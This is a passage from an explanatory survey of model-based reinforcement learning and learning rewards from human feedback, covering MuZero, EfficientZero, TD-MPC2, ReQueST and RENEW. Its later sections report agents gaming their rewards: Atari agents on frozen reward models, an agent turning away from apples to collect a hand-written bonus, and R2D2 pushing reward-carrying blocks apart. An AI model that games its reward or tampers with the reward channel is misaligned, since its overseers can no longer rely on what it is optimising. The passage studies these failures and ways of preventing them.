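Like Dream-MPC, MuZero and TD-MPC2 search before every action, so predicted rewards influence both which imagined actions they examine next and which action they take. MuZero chooses among discrete moves, as in a board game, while TD-MPC2 chooses among continuous actions, such as how hard to turn each joint of a robot.

### Three learned functions

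*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) presents MuZero, which consists of three functions trained together.

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state. In Atari games it takes the last 32 images and actions.
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a move, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state.
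- The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a value and a policy, which gives a probability for each move.

So g contains both the dynamics model and the reward model. Unlike Dreamer, MuZero has no decoder that reconstructs the image. Its latent states have to support good predictions of reward, value and policy, but they need not resemble the real state of the game.

In Go, chess and shogi, the only reward is the final result. Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward loss for these games and trained the value function to predict the result. MuZero's success at board games is therefore no evidence about reward models. That evidence has to come from games such as Atari games, where players score points during play.

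### How a predicted reward moves up the tree

Each simulation starts at the current state and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a new one. There the agent calls g and f once each and stores the predicted reward with the move. It then updates every move on the path. If the rest of the path from some state has m moves with predicted rewards r₁ to r_m, and ends in a state with value v, the first of those moves gets the estimate

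G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(m−1) r_m + γ^m v

This applies the decision rule from the first section to one path. A move's value Q is the average of G over all simulations that passed through it. As printed, MuZero's formulas omit the move's own reward, r₁, but the version in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) includes it.

To choose which move to simulate next, the agent picks the one with the highest

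Q̄ + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

n is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same state, and P is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move. The factor c is about 1.25 and grows very slowly with N. Q̄ is Q rescaled so that the lowest estimate in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. The first term favours moves with high predicted returns, and the second favours moves that the policy network prefers and the search has seldom tried.

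MuZero runs 50 simulations per search in Atari and 800 in board games. In Atari, it then draws its real move at random, with probabilities proportional to n^(1/T), where n is the number of times the search visited each move. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls to 0.25 late in training, which makes the most-visited move more likely to be chosen.

### A false high reward in a small tree

Suppose a search has two moves, left and right, each with a prior of 0.5, and no discounting. Every simulation through left returns 5. Right has a true reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 3, so left is better. Other estimates in the tree range from 0 to 10, so Q̄ is Q divided by 10. The table shows the visit counts after 20 simulations if the moves start with one visit each.

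| Predictions for right | Visits to left | Visits to right | Final estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Reward of 6 instead of 0 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| Correct reward, but the next state's value is 9 at first | 12 | 8 | 3.75 |

With the false reward, the next three simulations all go right. The search visits left only when left's bonus for having few visits has grown large enough.

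More simulations don't correct the false reward. MuZero stores the reward when it first simulates a move and looks it up on later visits, so every path through right includes the same false 6. The search can still choose left if it finds something better there, or if the predictions further down the right branch are bad enough. If deeper simulations value the state after right at −3 instead of 3, they return 6 − 3 = 3, and the average for right eventually falls below 5.

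In the last row, the error is in the value function, and search does correct it. Only the simulation that first reaches the state uses the value of 9. Later simulations go deeper and instead use predicted rewards and values from further on, which here add up to 3. By the fourth visit, the average for right has dropped to 4.5, below the average for left.

Real experience corrects the false reward. With 16 visits out of 20, the agent plays right 80% of the time at T = 1 and 99.6% of the time at T = 0.25. When it does, it receives a reward of 0, and the step becomes a training example for g. In Atari, MuZero also trains more often on steps where the value from the search differed greatly from the observed return, as it did here. Until g changes, though, the policy network learns to copy visit counts distorted by the false reward, so later searches start with a higher prior for right.

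When g misses a reward, the error is less likely to be corrected. If *right* actually earns 6 but g predicts 0, the search gives *right* 6 visits, as in the first row. At T = 1, the agent still plays *right* 30% of the time and discovers the reward, but at T = 0.25 it plays *right* only about 3% of the time.

Because of the rescaling, a very large false reward also makes it harder for the search to distinguish between other moves. If g predicted 100 for right, the rescaled gap between moves worth 5 and 3 elsewhere in the tree would shrink from 0.2 to about 0.02.

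### Training by unrolling the model

To train MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues start from a recorded state and apply g five times, using the actions that the agent really took. At every step they compare the predictions with what happened. The loss is

Σ (reward loss + value loss + policy loss) + a penalty on large weights

summed over the starting state and the five imagined steps. The target for the reward is the real reward at the same step. The target for the policy is the visit counts from the search. For the value in Atari, it is the next ten real rewards plus the value that a search found at the state after them.

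Unlike DreamerV3's training, MuZero's pairs imagined states with real rewards, as Talvitie's method did in Shooter. MuZero reuses recorded actions, so unlike Talvitie's method, it doesn't need to reset the environment. However, this also means that its reward model never trains on an action sequence that the agent didn't take.

MuZero reached a median of 2,041% of human performance over 57 Atari games, after 20 billion frames per game. More search at test time raised its Atari scores only slightly, and they levelled off at about 100 simulations. In Go, MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero, which used the true rules, even when both searched about a hundred times longer than in training. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the model is less accurate in Atari. An agent that used only the policy network also did well in Atari, so search may have had little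 left to improve.

### EfficientZero: predicting the total instead of the step

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero on MuZero and designed it to learn from about two hours of play per game. One of their changes to MuZero deals with the timing of rewards, the problem that caused Dreamer's missed rewards in RoboDesk.

The paper's example is Pong, a simple tennis game. If a player fails to move toward the ball, anyone can see that the player will lose the point. Predicting the exact frame when this will happen is much harder, and people don't try. A network that predicts each step's reward has to predict that frame, using imagined states that become less distinct the further ahead they are.

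The search doesn't need this precision, since it uses the rewards only as part of a sum. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum itself, the discounted total of rewards from the start of the imagined sequence up to the current step. Ye and colleagues call this total the value prefix. A recurrent network processes the imagined states in order and updates its prediction of the total at each step, so the prediction can be trained at every step.

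This changes what the network learns. For example, if the only reward in five steps is a 1 at the second step, the true running totals without discounting are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

| Prediction | Squared error on each step's reward | Squared error on the running total |
|---|---|---|
| The reward comes one step late | 2 | 1 |
| No reward comes | 1 | 4 |

Missing a reward is a smaller error than predicting it late when the network predicts single steps, but a far larger one when it predicts totals. Lee and colleagues got a similar effect for Dreamer by spreading the rewards over time, but they had to change the recorded rewards, which the value prefix leaves as they are. The value prefix has no such advantage for a reward at the last step of the sequence, where a late prediction can't be distinguished from a missing one.

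On 26 Atari games, EfficientZero averaged 194.3% of human performance, with a median of 109.0%. MuZero, with the same settings and amount of play, averaged 56.2%, with a median of 22.7%. Without the value prefix, EfficientZero's mean fell to 148.2% and its median to 55.2%. The value prefix helped mostly early in training.

Ye and colleagues also compared direct reward prediction with value prefix prediction on the same data, 100,000 steps of Pong from a half-trained agent. Direct reward prediction had lower error on the training data, but value prefix prediction had much lower error on held-out data after five imagined steps. The direct reward network had apparently memorized the timing of rewards in the training data without learning to predict it.

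Ye and colleagues also added a loss that pulls each predicted latent state toward the one encoded from the next real image. Removing this loss hurt performance more than removing the value prefix, lowering the mean to 88.1% and the median to 34.0%. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that a Dreamer agent does badly without its image loss, since rewards alone carry little information about the next state.

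### What a model may get wrong

MuZero's latent states are free to leave out anything that doesn't affect reward, value or policy. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives this idea an exact form. It rests on the Bellman update, which takes a policy and a function v that assigns a number to each state, and computes

average of r(s, a) + γ v(s′)

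over the policy's actions in state s and the next states s′ that follow. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same Bellman updates for all of them.

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and an action earns a reward of 2 and leads to a state worth 10. The update is then 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. A model that predicts the right reward but the wrong next state also gives 11 if the wrong state is worth 10. MuZero's model can therefore omit details that don't affect rewards or values, such as the colour of a wall.

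A model that predicts a reward of 11 and a next state worth nothing also gives an update of 11, even though its reward is badly wrong. The error shows up under a second value function that assigns 20 to the real next state and still assigns 0 to the imagined one, because the true update is then 20 while the model's remains 11. The more value functions the set contains, the less a model can offset an error in reward with an error in the next state's value. MuZero's separate reward loss also discourages this.

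The set of policies matters even more for counterfactual actions. If a policy always goes left, its Bellman updates contain no rewards for going right, so a model can assign any reward to going right and still be value equivalent for that policy. *Proper Value Equivalence*, a 2021 follow-up, requires a model only to give each policy in the set its correct long-run value. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) write in *What model does MuZero learn?* that the weakest version that still guarantees optimal planning covers every deterministic policy. The guarantee therefore needs correct predictions even for actions that the agent has never taken and has no data on.

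### Accuracy falls for unfamiliar actions

He and colleagues measured how far MuZero is from this ideal. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For a given action sequence, they compared the discounted sum of rewards the model predicted with the sum the environment gave. This measure excludes the value function but combines errors in the reward model with errors in the dynamics.

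Predictions for the agents' own behaviour were almost exact over short horizons and got steadily worse over longer ones, up to ten steps in the first two tasks and five in Breakout. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the others. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error, in all three tasks and throughout training.

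In the pole task and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. If a better policy doesn't score higher in the model, searching deeper in the model won't find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

In a further experiment to test the effect on planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated the value of new states by random play inside the model, so that predicted rewards alone decided the scores. They also replaced the policy network's prior with equal probabilities for all moves, which let the search explore freely. This search worked with the true dynamics and rewards, but with the learned model it did much worse in the pole task and failed completely in Lunar Lander and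 Breakout.

Restoring the prior improved planning, which then beat the policy network alone in the pole task and Lunar Lander, but never in Breakout. The gains in those two tasks were much smaller than with a perfect model. Early in training on the pole task, the prior also kept the search on action sequences for which the model's errors were smaller. He et al. conclude that the prior saves time and also keeps the search where the model is accurate.

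The small tree above shows how strong this restraint can be. If the prior for right is 0.05 instead of 0.5 and neither move has been visited yet, the search first tries right at about the hundredth simulation. A search of 50 simulations therefore never computes g's prediction for that move. This protects it from a falsely high reward on the right, but also makes it miss a correctly predicted reward of 6. During training, random noise added to the prior occasionally leads the search to try such moves.

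MuZero's comparisons are therefore most reliable between actions that it already takes fairly often. He et al. speculate that the model may mainly help the networks represent values and policies, and that planning itself may contribute little. The experiments support this only in part, because they involved removing the value network, which MuZero always has when it plays. They also cover only three deterministic tasks, and the agent tested lacks EfficientZero's extra loss, which might improve generalization.

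### From PlaNet to TD-MPC2

MuZero's tree search needs a list of possible moves. A robot with 20 joints that move continuously has no such list, and even limiting each joint to five settings would give about 95 trillion combinations. Agents for continuous actions sample whole action sequences instead.

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced PlaNet, an early agent that did this in a latent space learned from images. PlaNet used the cross-entropy method from the first section to search for the action sequence with the highest total predicted reward. Because its reward model took the latent state as input, it could score large batches of sequences without generating any images. It had no policy network or value function, so rewards beyond the planning horizon did not influence its actions. To plan further ahead with the same number of predictions, it repeated each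 action several times.

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) scores each candidate sequence by applying the decision rule from the first section to latent states. The final value after H steps comes from Q, which estimates the return from taking an action in a state and following the policy network afterwards. The planner refines its candidates over several rounds, much as the cross-entropy method does. Some candidates come from the policy network, and each search starts from the previous solution shifted by one step. The released code defaults to a horizon of three steps and six rounds of 512 candidates, so choosing one real action requires about 9,200 reward predictions. Picking the best of so many candidates favours those whose return is overestimated, as an earlier section explained.

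Like MuZero, TD-MPC2 trains its reward model on unrolled latent states, with the real reward at each step as the target. Like EfficientZero, it also trains those states to match the ones encoded from real observations. It predicts rewards and values as probabilities over bins, much as DreamerV3 does.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It performed better overall than DreamerV3 and the original TD-MPC. They also trained one agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks. All its networks receive a learned embedding of the current task, so the reward model can assign different rewards to the same movement depending on whether the task is to walk or to run.

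### How the horizon divides the work

If every step earns the same reward, the reward model contributes a fraction 1 − γ^H of a plan's score, and the value function contributes the rest. In the table, γ = 0.99 and each predicted reward is assumed to be wrong by at most e.

| Horizon H | Share of the score from predicted rewards | Most that reward errors can add | Weight of an error in the final value |
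|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | e | 0.99 |
| 3 | 3% | 3.0e | 0.97 |
| 12 | 11% | 11.4e | 0.89 |
| 50 | 39% | 39.5e | 0.61 |

With a three-step horizon, nearly all of the score comes from the value function. A longer horizon makes the score depend more on the reward model, but the dynamics model must then predict further ahead.

Missed rewards can mislead the planner even when the horizon is short. TD-MPC2's value function learns from the real rewards in the replay buffer, so it can account for a reward that the reward model misses. Suppose the agent can reach a goal that gives a one-time reward of 10, and the reward model predicts 0 there. A plan that reaches the goal within three steps scores 0, since the final value covers only what comes afterwards. A plan that waits for three steps and stops just short of the goal scores 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 after discounting. The planner therefore chooses to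 wait, and it makes the same choice at every later step.

Such hovering could help explain why the original TD-MPC failed to turn a block in Lee and colleagues' Hand task until they smoothed the rewards, although they did not test for it.

### Values that experience fails to correct

The heavy reliance on the value function has its own drawback. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy network actually earned over 100 episodes. The estimates were too high in all four tasks, and much more so in those with many action dimensions.

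| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, on a slide | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

In the running task, the estimate was almost 23 times the true return, even though TD-MPC2 trains toward the lower of two value estimates to limit this kind of overestimation.

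Trying an overrated action normally corrects its estimated value, but Lin and colleagues argue that TD-MPC2 often misses this correction because it collects data with one policy and trains its value function on another. The value function estimates the return from following the policy network, and its training targets assume that the policy network picks the next action. But the planner chooses the actions the agent actually takes, and therefore the data it collects. If the policy network favours an overrated action that the planner avoids, the replay buffer contains no example to correct the estimate. The error then spreads to earlier states through the training targets.

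They illustrate this with a graph of six states whose rewards are all known. From the left starting point, an agent that looks one step ahead always finds the reward of 10 and never visits the other end state, whose estimated value is too high. Starting from the right, the same agent goes to that overrated state and gets less than it could have. Lookahead delayed the correction of this value, because an agent without it would have visited the state early on.

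The remedy takes fewer than ten lines of code. It adds a term to the policy network's training objective that favors actions the planner was likely to choose, so the value function is rarely used to evaluate actions missing from the data. On 14 humanoid tasks with 61 action dimensions, the average return at the end of training more than doubled. On seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the gain was slight and came mostly from controlling the simulated dog.

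The overestimates shrank considerably in all four tasks, which supports the diagnosis. But better values may not explain the whole gain, because the policy network also supplies candidates to the planner, and imitating good plans improves those candidates. In tests on two tasks, a version whose policy network only copied the planner, without using the value function, did almost as well as the full method.

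Lin and colleagues also adapt a bound on the planner's loss that has separate terms for errors in the dynamics, the search and the value function. The value term is proportional to γ^H/(1 − γ^H), which at γ = 0.99 is about 21 times smaller for a horizon of 50 than for a horizon of 3. They use the bound to argue that TD-MPC2 often does well despite its inflated values because lookahead gives those values less weight than a policy without planning would. They say the weight falls by at least a factor of γ^(H−1), but with γ = 0.99 and three steps that factor is 0.98, which is almost no reduction. A more likely reason is that the planner only compares candidates, so an overestimate they share cancels out.

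The proof assumes that the reward function is known, on the grounds that this holds in most training. But TD-MPC2 plans with a learned reward model, and the bound has no term for that model's errors.

### Current methods

Later versions of MuZero remove some of its restrictions. Murphy lists Sampled MuZero, which handles large or continuous sets of actions, and Stochastic MuZero, which handles games with chance events, such as backgammon. MuZero Unplugged learns only from recorded data. Like Dreamer 4, it gets no new experience that could correct an overestimated reward.

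*EfficientZero V2* (2024) applies tree search to continuous control and aims to learn from little data. It averaged 242.8% of human performance on the 26 Atari games. On 20 control tasks with direct state measurements as input, it did about as well as TD-MPC2 and chose its actions faster. Extending TD-MPC2 to discrete actions has proved harder, and Hansen and colleagues described it as an open problem.

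## ReQueST: people judge imagined behaviour before the agent acts

MuZero and TD-MPC2 correct an overestimated reward by taking the action and receiving less than predicted. In a video game this loses a few points, but on a real machine it could cause an accident. ReQueST, an algorithm from 2019, trains the reward model on people's judgements of imagined behaviour before the agent acts. The method developed from experiments in which people judged recordings of real behaviour.

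### Learning rewards from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the true reward. People watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip they preferred. A reward model learned to predict these choices with the formula

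P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps one careless answer from forcing a large change in the predicted rewards.

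The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums, so adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the result when the clips have the same length. Comparisons therefore can't determine that constant. As an earlier section explained, such a constant can change an agent's choices if the agent can end the task. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks, but they did so because the endings would have given the agent hints about the goal.

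Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and each experiment required 30 minutes to five hours of human time. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched the results of training on the true reward in eight robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

To learn more from each label, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This made results worse on some tasks, but ReQueST and later methods also used disagreement to choose what to show people.

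### What happens when the labels stop

New labels kept arriving while these agents trained. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, some agents in Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless rallies.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues examined this problem in nine games. For each game, they took the finished reward model from the best run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed.

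The earlier agent had performed well with the same reward model. The new agent probably found overrated states that the earlier one had never visited, or had stopped visiting once new labels corrected the prediction. Even while labels were still arriving, Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily as predicted reward rose, but they found lasting reward hacking only when the labels had stopped.

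Later agents have long surpassed the ones trained in these experiments. Neither experiment used a dynamics model, so an agent had to do something harmful before anyone could label it as harmful.

### How ReQueST works

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) removed this limitation by asking people about imagined rollouts. They called the method ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

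1. The agent acts at random in the environment while nobody judges it, and a dynamics model learns from the recordings. For tasks with camera images, an encoder and a decoder also learn to turn images into latent states and back.
2. The program searches for imagined rollouts whose labels would teach the reward model a lot.
3. A person labels each step of these rollouts as good, neutral or unsafe.
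4. The reward model retrains on all the labels so far. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
5. The agent plans with both models and acts in the real environment.

The reward model consists of four classifiers that each estimate the probabilities of the three labels. ReQueST averages the estimates, multiplies each probability by a fixed reward for that label, and adds up the results. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues set the rewards to 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A state that is 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the planner ranks it below a state that is certain to be neutral, which gets 0. In a car-racing game, they used 10, 0 and −1 to keep the agent from driving too cautiously, and the same probabilities give 9 − 0.1 = 8.9.

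### Four kinds of query

The ideal query is the one whose answer most improves the agent's later performance. Finding it is impractical because it requires averaging over all possible rollouts of an agent that has already learned from the answer. ReQueST instead creates one rollout for each of four simpler aims. The table shows what each aim can expose and where the queries went in the navigation task, a square map with a goal and a trap.

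| The rollout maximizes | Error it can expose | Location in the navigation task |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the four classifiers | Rewards that the labels so far leave open | Edges of the goal and the trap |
| Predicted reward | False high rewards | The upper right corner at first, then inside the goal |
| The negative of predicted reward | Harmless states that the reward model rates as unsafe | Inside the trap |
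| Distance from states already labelled | Errors that all four classifiers share | Corners of the map |

High-reward queries search imagined behaviour for states that the reward model overrates, much as the agents of Ibarz and colleagues did in the game. In the navigation task, for example, Reddy and colleagues started the reward model off with a few labelled demonstrations that crossed neutral ground and then entered the goal, further up and to the right. The model extrapolated from these and predicted even higher reward further in that direction. Its first high-reward queries therefore lay in the upper right corner, far beyond the goal. Once those states had neutral labels, the queries moved into the goal.

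Low-reward queries also supply more examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary recordings. In the car-racing game, these queries showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, and dropping them hurt performance more than dropping any other kind of query.

Missed rewards are the hardest errors for ReQueST to find. If all four classifiers confidently rate a valuable state as neutral, searching for disagreement or high predicted reward won't find it. Only the novelty query is likely to reach such a state, because it ignores predicted reward. However, in a test on handwritten digits, novelty queries helped at first but later wasted labels, because images that were far apart by the program's measure still showed the same few digits.

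### Realism against information

An imagined rollout can be informative and also impossible. ReQueST balances the two by choosing the rollout τ with the highest

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures one of the four aims, p is the rollout's probability according to the learned models, and λ is a constant that sets the weight of realism. Suppose one rollout has J = 1 and a probability of 0.1, and another has J = 3 and a probability of 0.0001. Their totals are 1 − 2.3λ and 3 − 9.2λ. If λ is below about 0.29, ReQueST shows the person the improbable rollout, and above that it shows the realistic one.

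At λ = 0, the imagined agent may jump to any state. At λ = ∞, each imagined state must be the one that the dynamics model predicts. An intermediate value worked best for the digits and λ = 0 for navigation, while car racing needed λ = ∞. In car racing, the optimized rollouts were incomprehensible, and so people couldn't label them usefully, even at high values of λ, until Reddy and colleagues added further restrictions, such as starting each rollout from a recorded state.

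### A trap that the agent never entered

During training in the navigation task, the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test it started in the upper right corner, close to the trap, with the goal on the far side. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that used labels only on real behaviour in the training environment. In one, the agent followed the current reward model, much as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. In the other, it moved at random.

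ReQueST's reward model detected 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never visited one. The other methods' reward models detected none, and their agents had a 75% failure rate. Those agents had almost never been near the trap in training, so nobody had been able to label it.

Several features of the experiment favoured ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues deliberately placed the two starting points in opposite corners. The users were programs that labelled states without error, using the true reward function. They also wrote the dynamics model by hand instead of training one, and each query was a single jump from the start to any position on the map. ReQueST could therefore query the users about the trap directly, without simulating a route to it.

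Much of the advantage came from being able to ask about any position. A simpler method that picked positions at random across the map also learned, but needed more labels. When the test began in the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

Car racing was a harder test because it used camera images, a world model trained like Ha and Schmidhuber's, and the same starting conditions in training and test. ReQueST still did better than both alternatives, whose queries rarely showed the car off the road. But the users were again simulated, and the random driving used to train the world model could be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues suggest reusing one world model for many tasks, so the risk arises only once, or training it on careful human demonstrations.

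### Real people, apples and a cliff

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, used such demonstrations and replaced the simulated users with real people. Their agent sees a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two lie in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

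Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours, with instructions to see and do as much as possible without falling. The dynamics model learned to predict future images by training on their 15,000 recordings.

Contractors spent another 10 person-hours labelling imagined clips of 50 steps. Instead of choosing among three labels, they drew a curve beneath each video, which Rahtz and colleagues call a reward sketch, to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve stood at 0 with no apple in view, rose towards 1 as the agent approached an apple, and dropped straight to −1 near the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The reward model trained on those sketches, and the program then created 200 more clips, half with high predicted reward and half with low. Rahtz and colleagues used no disagreement or novelty queries.

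To choose its actions, the agent simulated 128 random plans of 100 steps each, which required 12,800 reward predictions. It carried out the first 50 actions of the plan with the highest predicted return and then planned again. An episode that lasts about 15 seconds for a human player took the agent about 15 minutes, even with the simulations spread over 50 machines.

The ReQueST agent ate about two of the three apples on average. An agent moving at random ate about one and fell off the edge in roughly half of its episodes. Rahtz and colleagues also trained R2D2, a standard agent without a dynamics model, on the true reward of 1 per apple and −1 per fall. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times during training. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and all those during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

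R2D2 was therefore the more competent agent, but it had the advantage of access to the true reward. ReQueST's planning method may explain part of the gap. The sketches assigned no reward to stepping on the button, and every random plan was some turns followed by a straight walk, so no single plan could cross the button and then turn toward the gate. Rahtz and colleagues did not test these limitations separately.

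In a test without sketches, with only good, neutral and unsafe labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. About 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of success. A sketch also rewards approaching an apple, which far more clips show.

### A hand-written bonus

The sketches reward being near an apple, and an apple disappears once the agent eats it, so the best policy would be to walk up to an apple and stand there without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written rule that gives the agent a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward reaches at least 0.7 and then falls to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The reward model should produce this pattern when a nearby apple disappears.

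The bonus dominates the planner's choice. With a discount factor of 0.99, a plan that earns the maximum predicted reward of 1 at each of 100 steps scores about 63, and a single bonus in roughly the first 45 steps adds more than that to a plan's score.

The agent sometimes earned the bonus without eating anything. It walked up to an apple, turned sharply away so that the predicted reward dropped, then looked back and did the same again. This worked because the hand-written rule treated an apple out of view like an apple eaten. The reward model's predictions were correct, since the contractors' instructions were to draw 0 whenever no apple was visible, but it processed one image at a time and so couldn't distinguish the two cases. Rahtz and colleagues concluded that designers should decide early in a project whether the reward model needs a memory of earlier images.

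### Blocks that carry the reward

In another version of the arena, the environment delivers its reward through two red blocks, and the agent receives a number based on the distance between them. When the blocks are about one metre apart, the reward is 0. To send a reward of 1, the environment moves one block a metre further away. If the agent pushes this block, the reward is wrong for only one step, because the environment puts the block back. But pushing the other block changes the distance for the rest of the episode.

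R2D2 learned to push the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode. The rewards for apples no longer affected the distance, and the agent barely ate any. Only ReQueST could do the task. It touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the cliff version, because blocks in the smaller arenas were hard to avoid.

Two differences from R2D2 protected ReQueST, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. ReQueST's planner used predicted rewards rather than rewards read from the blocks, so moving the blocks gave it no advantage. The contractors also drew a reward of −1 whenever the agent came close to a block, while R2D2 received no penalty for touching one. The result doesn't show whether a ReQueST agent would leave the blocks alone if nobody had marked them as dangerous. A later section covers the theory of such interference, called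 reward tampering.

### People can judge only what the dynamics model draws

While sketching rewards, contractors saw only images from the dynamics model, not the real arena. Apples flickered in and out of these images, and long rollouts sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to draw 0 when a clip was too blurry to follow, and to treat a half-visible apple as absent if they weren't sure it was real. An error in the dynamics model could therefore cause the reward model to miss a reward. Talvitie's method in Shooter avoided this by labelling distorted images with the real game's rewards, but it required taking the action in the real game.

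Rahtz and colleagues traced some failures by looking at the imagined plans the agent had rejected. In one case the agent turned around and walked away from an apple in plain view. One of its imagined plans had led to the apple, but the reward model had failed to respond to it. Such complete misses were rare, and more often the predicted reward flickered along with the imagined apple or stayed just under the threshold for the bonus. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the dynamics model was the main cause of these errors too. More sketches would probably not have helped much, because performance levelled off after about 250.

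A sharp image can also mislead people. If the dynamics model predicted solid ground where the cliff begins, a contractor would label the step as safe. That label would be correct for the image, so more labels of the same kind would only reinforce the model's mistake about the cliff.

The dynamics model doesn't always have to simulate an accident for the agent to avoid it. Rahtz and colleagues repeated the experiment after deleting every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, and the agent was about as safe as before. Contractors had marked the area near the edge as bad, so the agent kept away from it without the model ever simulating a fall. This works only if there are visible signs of danger before the accident. They give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where the cup can go from safe to broken with almost no warning.

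In principle, people could also test the finished agent in imagination and release it only if it behaved well, but the imagined arena wasn't accurate enough. The reward model's error on held-out sketches also poorly predicted the agent's performance, so Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this would not be an option in the real world, where each trial could cause the accident that the method is meant to prevent.

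### RENEW: judging the physics instead of the behaviour

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, July 2026) uses human judgements to repair the dynamics model. It starts from the observation that people easily spot gross violations of physics, such as an object passing through a wall, even in tasks they couldn't perform themselves.

The wording of the question people answer affects what the reward model learns. Suppose a dynamics model wrongly allows an agent to walk through the walls of a maze. One imagined rollout reaches the goal in three steps by going through a wall, while another takes seven steps to go around it. A person asked which is better at the task may choose the shortcut, and a reward model trained on that answer would encourage model exploitation. RENEW has people choose the more realistic rollout instead.

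It then applies the comparison formula of Christiano and colleagues, with one substitution. The sum of predicted rewards becomes the sum of log p, where p is the probability that the dynamics model gives to each next state. For two single steps with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the formula reduces to

P(step 1 judged more realistic) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to stopping at a wall and 0.6 to passing through it, it predicts that people will call stopping more realistic 25% of the time. When a person chooses stopping as more realistic, training raises its probability relative to passing through.

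A dynamics model must learn far more from each answer than a reward model, because it predicts a whole state instead of one number. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to train a dynamics model from scratch to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. At three to five seconds each, those comparisons would take a person roughly 800 to 1,400 hours.

RENEW therefore starts with a trained dynamics model and focuses on its weak points. It trains three copies of the model, finds states where their predictions disagree, and draws most of its questions from those states. It measures the disagreement again after each round of training. The table shows the percentage of maze transitions predicted correctly before and after 1,600 comparisons, averaged over ten runs.

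| Maze size | Before | After, questions spread evenly | After, RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On a 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle, the model's error after 100,000 comparisons was about half as large with RENEW as with evenly spread questions. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, evenly spread questions raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that training on questions about well-understood states can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

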